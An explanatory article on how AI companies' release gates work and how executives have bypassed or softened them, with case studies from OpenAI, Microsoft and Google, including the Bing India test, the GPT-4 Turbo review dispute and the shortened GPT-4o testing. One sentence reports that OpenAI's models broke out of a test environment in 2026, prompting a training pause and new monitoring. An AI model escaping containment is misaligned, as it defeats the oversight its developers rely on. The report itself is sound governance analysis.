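# Informal executive overrides of AI release controls, and what makes them accountable

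## How an AI release gate works and what counts as an informal override

A *release gate* is a check that a model or product must pass, under the organisation's own rules, before anyone deploys it. Several companies that build large AI models began publishing such rules in September 2023. The general term for these documents is *safety framework*, and they set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company continues training or releases it. Twelve companies had published one when METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve include conditions for halting a deployment.

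In most of these companies, the same organisation writes the rules, runs the tests and makes the release decision, so its leaders are well placed to set the rules aside. An *override* is a decision by someone with power to go ahead with a release even though the product has not passed the gate or the reviewers object. Managers in aviation, banking, medicine and accounting have overruled engineers, risk officers and auditors for decades, and those fields have tried many ways of holding them accountable.

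### One model's way through the gate

Suppose that an invented company wants to sell an invented model called Heron. The steps it meets come from real frameworks.

A release gate starts with testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests for three kinds of ability: helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, with the best available software around it, because an attacker would want the same setup. They treat the scores as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better techniques may later draw more out of it. Heron's testers can report a worrying score but cannot hold the launch.

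The company then compares the scores with thresholds it set in advance. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if, roughly, it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who holds the power to stop AI projects, compares this kind of advance commitment to medical trials, where researchers define success in writing before they see the results. Otherwise, people tend to adjust the standard to fit the results.

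The comparison also involves judgement. A test score is a stand-in for a real-world ability, and under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also requires "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That judgement can make the gate stricter or more lenient. On the stricter side, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

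An internal safety group now reads one report on Heron's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose narrower conditions. The group only advises. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group and can decide without it.

In most companies, an executive makes the release decision. At Cohere, according to METR, the chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist; at Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates make it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) decide together. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than at each launch.

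Heron's executive is the first person in the chain with *stop authority*, the power to block or halt a release rather than only advise against it. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress this distinction and point to the poll before a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn. One "no-go" holds the rocket, and nobody has to win an argument first. At Heron's gate, no-gos from people below the executive are only advice, however many there are.

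OpenAI has set up something closer to the rocket poll for part of its training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes alerts for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike Heron's gate, where the burden of proof in practice falls on whoever wants to wait, this rule puts it on whoever wants to continue.

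Under *separation of duties*, the usual safeguard, the person who wants a release cannot also approve it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser. Its signatories agree to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and giving assurance about serious risks across the levels of the company, but an executive could still both own a risk and approve the release.

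*Board review* means that the directors, or a committee of them, examine a decision and can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's directors may reverse a release decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer inform the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, after approving a risk report. Both bodies must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers already create. Naver, a South Korean company, goes further on paper by giving its board or the board's risk committee the final decision on AI risks.

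*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first framework, makes a good case for giving directors an explicit power to reverse decisions, which it welcomes because they otherwise have little choice but to fire the chief executive or accept the decision. Directors' ability to use this power well depends on what they know. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases. Unless directors in that position have another source, they hear about a dispute from one of the parties to it.

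### Formal and informal overrides

In a *formal override*, a named person follows a written procedure and records the reasons. An *informal override* happens outside that procedure, with no prior record, stated reason or notice to a body that could reverse it. An override can be informal even when the executive has the authority to make the final decision, for example if they hear the safety group's objection in a corridor and launch anyway.

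Accountants define an override differently, by its motive. COSO, an American committee of accounting and finance associations that publishes guidance on internal controls, uses "override" only for managers who overrule procedures for illegitimate ends, such as inflating earnings before a share sale. It calls a legitimate departure "management intervention". Motive is hard to establish, however, and a leader who rushes out a product often sincerely believes that it is safe. COSO also describes how the two look from outside. Interventions are generally overt and follow a policy or are reported to the appropriate staff, while overrides usually leave no document. This distinction is more useful here because an outsider can check for a document.

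The person who overrides a control need not have bad intentions. *Management Override*, the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's guidance for local governments, describes someone with a strong personality, or someone with "too many important things to do" to follow procedure. An override left unchecked can cancel the effect of other controls, so the damage can spread beyond the one decision.

A related device is the *logged exception*, a record of a departure from a rule that states who allowed it, why and for how long. Banking has some of the clearest versions. Under the rulebook of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), staff may override the output of a risk model within limits. They must document and justify the change and get approval at the right level. If a business line wants the override, the risk function must review it before it takes effect. Heron's company could,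 for example, allow a release without one monitoring tool until a fixed date, with a named officer's signature.

### Six ways round the gate

Heron's reviewers want four more weeks, and the chief executive wants to launch on Friday. There are six ways to get there.

1. **Skip the gate.** Heron goes out with no review. This need not look like defiance, since the chief executive can call the new version a minor update that the rules do not cover. Under OpenAI's rules an incremental update counts if its abilities jump unexpectedly, and the safety group settles doubtful cases. Whoever rules on scope can let a model past without ever discussing its safety.

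2. **Claim a clearance that nobody gave.** The chief executive tells colleagues or directors that the safety team or the lawyers have signed off. It works best on people who have no separate line to the reviewers.

3. **Shorten the review.** The reviewers keep their role and lose their time. The Decoder, a news site, noted reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews sharply since GPT-4; Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". A faster review that completes every required test is no override. One that stops on Friday with tests unfinished is.

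4. **Change the findings.** Someone softens a sentence, reads an ambiguous score as falling below the threshold, or finds a more agreeable reviewer. The file then shows a chief executive who followed advice, which makes this route very hard to detect from the file alone.

5. **Rewrite the rule.** If Heron cannot clear the bar, the company lowers it.

6. **Overrule openly, in writing.** The chief executive records that the reviewers object, answers them, and signs.

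Only the last is a formal override as it stands, and only if a written procedure provides for it. Rewriting the rule is harder to classify, because companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks in a field that changes this fast. Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, and argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful will set the pace. The company published the new version with a changelog,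 and its rules give the board the final say on amendments.

A revision to the release requirements becomes an override when leaders make it because a waiting product cannot pass. The two can look the same from outside, since both produce a new version number and a short explanation. Companies can partly guard against this by deciding in advance when they may loosen the requirements. OpenAI allows itself to reduce safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, the company publicly acknowledges it, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

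### Why anyone may override at all

One reason to let executives override reviewers is that reviewers make mistakes, though giving them the last word would be simpler. Tests raise false alarms, and a group that treats every unresolved doubt as a crossed threshold will sometimes hold back a harmless model. COSO argues that intervention can be legitimate because nobody can design a process that anticipates every risk and condition. Reviewers also have an incentive to be too cautious, since people may blame them for a disaster they let through but seldom for a benefit they held up. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want more people to be able to say no, acknowledge this danger and give the example of a surgeon who keeps the death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

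Delay has downsides too. After its models broke out of a test environment in 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. In medicine, patients can die waiting, which is why the strongest arguments for overruling reviewers come from drug regulation.

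Overrides can help improve the gate. Under the CBUAE rules, a risk model that staff override often and materially no longer counts as fit for purpose, and the bank must recalibrate or replace it. If Heron's company overrules the same test at every launch, there is a problem with either the test or the leadership, and a log of the overrides could help someone find out which.

### What commercial pressure does to the decision

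Some invented figures show how the person deciding can be sincere and still get it wrong. Launching Heron this week rather than in four weeks brings the company $40 million in subscriptions that would otherwise go to a rival. The reviewers estimate a 1 in 200 chance that Heron's unfinished safeguards lead to a disaster, which would cost $20 billion and which four more weeks of work would prevent. The expected harm is $20 billion divided by 200, or $100 million. The company would bear about 5% of that, or $5 million, through lawsuits and lost customers.

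So the company expects to gain $35 million by launching, while the expected loss to everyone combined is at least $60 million. The actual figure is higher, because much of the $40 million only moves from one company to another. The gain is certain, comes this week and appears in the accounts, while the harm is uncertain, comes later and falls largely on people who have no say in the launch.

A chief executive who cares about the possible harm can still prefer to launch on Friday if they think the reviewers are exaggerating the risk. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000, the expected harm falls to $10 million and launching looks right for nearly everyone. No one can measure a probability like that precisely, so the decision depends on an estimate, and the person with the most to gain chooses it. Experience would also be slow to correct an estimate that is too low. Even if the reviewers'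 odds are right, ten such launches in a row would pass without a disaster about 95% of the time, and by then the reviewers would have a reputation for false alarms.

### Five questions for any override

A leader who overrides a release gate may be right, so the override alone shows little about whether the leader acted well. Reviewers can still check how the leader made the decision. Five questions cover most of what they need to check, and they apply to an aircraft's certificate or a trading limit as well as to a model. The questions draw largely on the conditions that Rosenbacke and colleagues set for a decision someone can be held accountable for. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and the paper acknowledges that the theory behind its proposals does not prove that they will work.

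1. **Was there a named decider?** A committee or "the company" will not do. Someone must be able to ask a particular person afterwards why the launch went ahead.

2. **Did anyone make a record before the act?** A record written afterwards can prove that the leader heard the objection. It cannot prove that the objection could have changed anything.

3. **Did the objector get a written answer?** The record should show whether the decider accepted the challenge, overrode it or ignored it. Some organisations provide for *formal dissent*, a procedure by which an objector can take a disagreement up a separate chain and must get a recorded answer. It helps if the objector's pay and promotion do not depend on the launch.

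4. **Did someone who does not report to the decider get notice?** A memo that goes only to the chief executive's own staff informs people whom the chief executive can dismiss.

5. **Was there a real chance of reversal?** Somebody needed the power to undo the decision, the information to judge it, and enough time.

The same override can get a yes to some of these questions and a no to others. A chief executive might sign a careful memo, reply to every objection and send the file to the directors on the Monday after a Friday launch. The answer to the first four questions is then yes, but the answer to the fifth depends on how the company released Heron. If Heron runs on the company's own servers, the directors can switch it off on Monday, after three days of risk. If the company has published Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have copied them by then, and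 the directors can't reverse the release.

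## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a review body it shared with Microsoft, to release its models. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and built products on its models. The Deployment Safety Board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

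OpenAI and Microsoft set up the safety board's process in 2021, as Microsoft (2023) explained in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. Staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, drawing on adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought it appropriate. Microsoft then ran its own second review of each product. It said several models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint process.

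Microsoft's description of the safety board leaves out who sat on it, how it settled disagreements between the companies, and whether either company could go ahead without its approval. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, later testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom report, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

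Much of the evidence about these years comes from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, based on more than a hundred interviews, and from the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that spring. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued on the grounds that its leaders abandoned its charitable mission. Few of the main witnesses are neutral. Musk and two former OpenAI executives who gave evidence, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, each founded a competing AI company, and Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI.

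### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in a new version of Bing in India. The safety board had not approved the model. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test, then reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle. Their letter relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm the story.

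The New Yorker describes what appears to be the same test, though it calls the model an early version of ChatGPT. It reports that Microsoft released the model without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

This was the simplest kind of informal override, in which a company skips the required approval. None of these accounts names the person who decided to go ahead, gives a reason, or establishes whether anyone at OpenAI agreed. The approval may have been easier to skip because the two companies shared the safety board. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a search engine to put them in, so Microsoft could start the test even if the board withheld approval.

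The test seems to have done little damage. The New Yorker says that neither it nor the other lapses of the period caused a security crisis. But Carroll Wainwright, another OpenAI researcher, saw them as part of a "continual slide toward emphasizing products over safety".

Microsoft's public launch of the Bing chatbot in early 2023 was a separate event. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building the chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI's objection concerned whether the product was ready.

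### Two features without approval

OpenAI's directors were already learning of important decisions late. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the whole board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is close to Musk, with whom she has four children, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

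At a December 2022 meeting, the New Yorker reports, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved a variety of features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents, which showed that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

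An employee pulled Tasha McCauley, a director, aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

Toner's request shows that a director can check a claimed clearance with little effort by asking for the approval itself rather than a summary of it. She needed no technical expertise or investigation. But this works only when a director knows there is something to ask about. Nobody had told the directors about the India test, so they had no reason to request its file. They found out because one employee was willing to mention it in passing.

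Altman answered in general terms at the trial, saying he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" (KTVU, *Live updates*). It may have been an honest mistake, since a chief executive who hears that a review has gone well may not know which features it covered. The directors would have been misinformed either way, which is a good reason for them to see the approvals directly.

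Staff warnings continued after GPT-4's release in 2023. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, e-mailed directors that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He wrote that the company put product and revenue first, model capabilities second, and safety third. McCauley e-mailed her fellow directors that they should increase their scrutiny.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the general counsel

Later in 2023, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo. Murati, then its chief technology officer, says Altman told her that the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. According to the New Yorker, he replied over Slack, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". A representative of OpenAI, where Kwon is still an executive, told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

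Murati repeated her account under oath in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. She said "No" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Peters (2026) reported for The Verge in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had confirmed that what Kwon told her and what Altman told her "were not the same thing", and to be safe, she made sure that the model went through the safety board.

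The best evidence therefore indicates that the safety board did review GPT-4 Turbo. Peters does not name the model, but the details match, and OpenAI's own lawyer called the dispute "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever in October 2025. Murati's account does not establish when the review took place or what the board concluded.

Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had described the dispute in a memo to other directors under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that the screenshots in that section all came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon, so the memo does not independently confirm her account. He could not say whether Kwon still held the title of general counsel, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman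 supported or opposed a review, but he realised in hindsight that he knew it only second-hand.

Kwon's reply is good evidence that he had not given the advice Altman attributed to him. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Altman could have misunderstood something Kwon said. Murati, who dealt with both men, took the less charitable view. The exchange would have caused less trouble if the companies had required whoever granted an exemption from review to do so in writing. Murati could then have asked to see the exemption, as Toner had asked to see the approvals.

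Murati's position kept the model in the review process. She could message the general counsel and expect an answer, and she was senior enough to send the model to the safety board anyway. An engineer a few levels down might have had to take the chief executive's word.

At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on non-profit governance, gave an opinion on facts he had been asked to assume. While questioning him, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The claim that there was no review conflicts with Murati's testimony, but Schizer's point about false statements to colleagues does not depend on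 that claim.

The India test and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute are easy to confuse because both involve a version of GPT-4 and the same safety board. Microsoft used an early GPT-4 in India in 2022 before the safety board had approved it. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute took place inside OpenAI in 2023, and Murati says the review went ahead. Anyone who claims that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without review may be mixing up the two or treating Molo's premise as fact.

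On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors in Musk's lawsuit took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati and the directors.

Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and OpenAI director, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But he joined the board in August 2024, so he was not a director during these disputes.

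### Why the directors could not make the firing stick

OpenAI's directors had unusual formal power. They ran a non-profit that controlled the company, and they had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success or even its survival. But they depended on the company's leaders to keep them informed, as McCauley pointed out in her testimony. By late 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

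OpenAI did not explicitly give its board the power to reverse safety decisions until December 2023, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The board had tried and failed to remove Altman before then.

For at least a year, Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal. He testified that he waited until departures had left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That autumn the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

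The directors do not seem to have tested this evidence much. Sutskever suggested people they might talk to, but he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He had not checked Murati's accounts with the other people involved either, saying it "didn't occur to me". He later called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Secrecy helped the directors act before Altman could stop them, but it also kept them from hearing his side or Kwon's.

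On 17 November 2023 the directors fired Altman. On legal advice, they said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Toner testified that there was no single cause and described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. It would therefore be wrong to present either the India test or the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as the reason for the firing.

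Altman returned in less than five days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they needed investors, Microsoft and the staff to keep working with the company. All three had other options or strong reasons to want him back.

Thrive, a venture capital firm, had been about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares for millions of dollars. According to the New Yorker, Thrive put the investment on hold within hours of Altman's firing and suggested that the deal would go through only if he returned. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing moments before it happened, then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. The Verge (2026) reported that more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, with Murati's name first.

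Murati's signature is striking because the case against Altman relied so heavily on material from her. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) recounted that she testified he was at times deceptive, and answered "not always" when a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023. But she wanted him to remain chief executive and feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him. Robertson and colleagues quoted her criticism that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Her position was consistent, because she could believe her own complaints about Altman and still think that the directors had handled them badly.

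The employees had money at stake, but the directors had also given them little to weigh against it. Staff learned that Altman had lacked candour, but not what he had lacked candour about. Publishing the memo would have been risky because much of it was second-hand and unchecked. If the directors had first interviewed Kwon and Murati and gathered the approval records, they could have published a short list of documented incidents. Staff might still have preferred Altman, but they would have known what the dispute was about.

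In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says the directors also considered a proposal that weekend to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The proposal failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. When executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy the company and so defeat its mission, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That may have been a fair reading of the non-profit's duties, but Sutskever disagreed in this case and changed sides because he believed OpenAI would not survive without Altman.

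Altman demanded the resignations of the directors who had moved against him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board. The New Yorker reports that they were selected after close conversations with Altman, who had texted Microsoft's chief executive to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. Altman therefore had a say in choosing the people who would judge his conduct.

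Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. A director without that experience can still ask for an approval record, as Toner did, but may find it harder to tell which features to ask about.

### An outside review with no written report

The departing directors had made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. According to the New Yorker, Altman at first resisted any outside investigation, telling two people that its mere existence would make him look guilty. He denies this. Taylor and Summers insisted on controlling the inquiry and hired WilmerHale, a law firm that had investigated the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

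People involved disagree about how thorough the WilmerHale inquiry was. Six people close to it told the magazine that it seemed designed to limit transparency, and some of them said the investigators did not at first contact important figures at the company. One employee believed its purpose was to acquit Altman. Some of the lawyers involved defended it as "an independent, careful, comprehensive review", and Taylor called it thorough and independent. WilmerHale did interview Sutskever. He testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but felt too removed to judge the investigation itself.

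In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay as chief executive. It published a statement of about 800 words acknowledging a "breakdown in trust", but no report, because WilmerHale had not written one. The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally. A person close to the inquiry said that the two directors' personal attorneys had advised in part against putting the findings in writing. Taylor said that the briefings left "no need for a formal written report". Altman rejoined the board soon afterwards.

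Companies sometimes keep such findings oral to limit legal liability, and a written report could have helped Musk or anyone else who sued. But OpenAI could have released a summary. Uber's directors, who also hired a law firm to investigate their company before its chief executive left in 2017, published thirteen pages. Without a summary, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale looked into the India test, the missing GPT-4 approvals or Kwon's message. The New Yorker's sources say the lawyers spent much of their effort looking for clear criminality. An executive can override a release gate without committing a crime, so a finding of no crime leaves most questions about these episodes unanswered.

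A written record does not prevent every dispute. When Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, objected to the company's conversion to a structure that allowed limited profits, the minutes recorded him as abstaining. Notes from the time show him voting against it, and the New Yorker reports that his vote was apparently changed to an abstention without his consent, after a lawyer warned that his dissent might invite further investigation. OpenAI answers that several employees remember him abstaining, but in this case there are at least minutes and notes to compare.

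Accounts conflict even about who heard WilmerHale's findings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that continuing questions about the inquiry could lead to a second one, whose investigators would have to start by asking people what they remembered of the first.

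## Reviews softened or shortened before launch at Google and OpenAI

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Outsiders have a harder time judging a launch that did go through a review, because the company can point to the review even if it changed nothing. Google reviewed its chatbot Bard in March 2023, and OpenAI reviewed its model GPT-4o in May 2024 and an update to it in April 2025. In each case, staff objected to the product or to the time they had to check it, and the company launched anyway.

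### Google's Bard

Google built a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and hurried to catch up. Investigations by Bloomberg and the New York Times in April 2023 describe what happened next. Both draw on internal documents and on current and former employees, most of them anonymous. Bloomberg's appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), and the Times's appeared in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

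Jen Gennai led Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles. In December 2022 she told the group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Child safety still required a score of 100%. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough, rather than 99%.

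Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, also met with the executives on a council that reviewed advanced technology. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, Gennai recalled his message to them as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." By her account, some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

One Google employee who tried Bard wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another wrote that its scuba-diving answers could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 people viewed.

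In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the risks. She answered that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She also told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

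Calling Bard an experiment made the launch easier. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of a product with that label. Gennai also told the New York Times that, because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to proceed, which would have limited them to listing the risks.

Gennai's position has some merit. A limited release exposes fewer people to a faulty product, and many organisations separate the staff who assess a risk from the managers who decide whether to accept it. But the leaders could have read the recommendation and rejected it. Without it, they could approve Bard with no written record of overruling anyone. Neither investigation establishes whether they knew what the reviewers originally wrote.

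The two accounts of Gennai's edits may both be true, since she could have lengthened the list of risks while softening the description of each. Anyone with both versions of the document could check by comparing them. She could have avoided the dispute by leaving the reviewers' text alone and attaching a note on where she thought they were wrong, so that the leaders had to choose between two signed opinions.

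Google might have overruled the reviewers anyway, since a company that doesn't require a review has little reason to treat its result as binding. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for those of cloud services and a few sensitive subjects such as biometrics.

Google reorganised the reviewers within a year. Gennai left the group around January 2024, and Google moved 90% of the group's staff to its trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson quoted in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. In April 2024 Google also moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to bring them closer to the people building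 the models. In *Building for our AI future*, Google promised the move would bring "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

By February 2025, Google (2025) described a launch process with "clear requirements, mitigation support, and leadership reviews". Requirements are an improvement on voluntary reviews, but leadership review is less of a change because Bard had one too. Leadership reviews would help more if the leaders received the reviewers' own words.

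### GPT-4o's week of testing

A July 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, described how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Testers had to fit the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from staff. One of the Post's anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

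*Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, Fortune, 2024) reported that the testers had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. Its sources said OpenAI chose the deadline of 13 May largely to draw attention away from the new AI features Google planned to show at its developer conference on 14 May.

The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, but she said the date could not change. She had delayed launches for them before, and in 2023 she had made sure GPT-4 Turbo went to the Deployment Safety Board.

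OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team that ran the tests told the Washington Post that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had prepared by rehearsing the tests and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

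The representative had also agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea because leaders are more likely to accept a bad result if they can still hold the event. But the plan could only help with problems that testers found in time, and the team had to warn OpenAI's internal reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, that they would have little time to analyse the results.

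According to the safety team's representative, OpenAI hurried the testing but completed it. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the testing had not been fully completed or verified by launch day, and that OpenAI launched on the safety team's preliminary view that the model was safe.

The same source said a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might be a "high" risk for persuasion, the ability to change people's views. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the original "medium" rating was correct.

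OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the official safety record for the model, supports the company's rating. It rates persuasion "borderline medium", as the Safety Advisory Group recommended. In experiments on political opinions, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. But OpenAI published the card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch, so outsiders could not check the rating before the launch. The outside groups METR and Apollo Research assessed the model only after OpenAI had released the text version. Outside testers also kept working until late June, mostly on voice features that OpenAI had held back.

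Two lawsuits blame Altman personally. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, allege that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar allegation. The press investigations of 2024 do not blame Altman personally. The Washington Post attributes the launch date to OpenAI's "leaders", and Fortune's sources say Murati refused the extra time.

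Held promised more time for testing in future. Two months after the Post's report, OpenAI launched its next model, o1. A source told Fortune that Altman pushed for a quick release to impress investors, and that the company overruled many of Murati's teams, who thought o1 was not ready. Two directors on the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, answered that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations".

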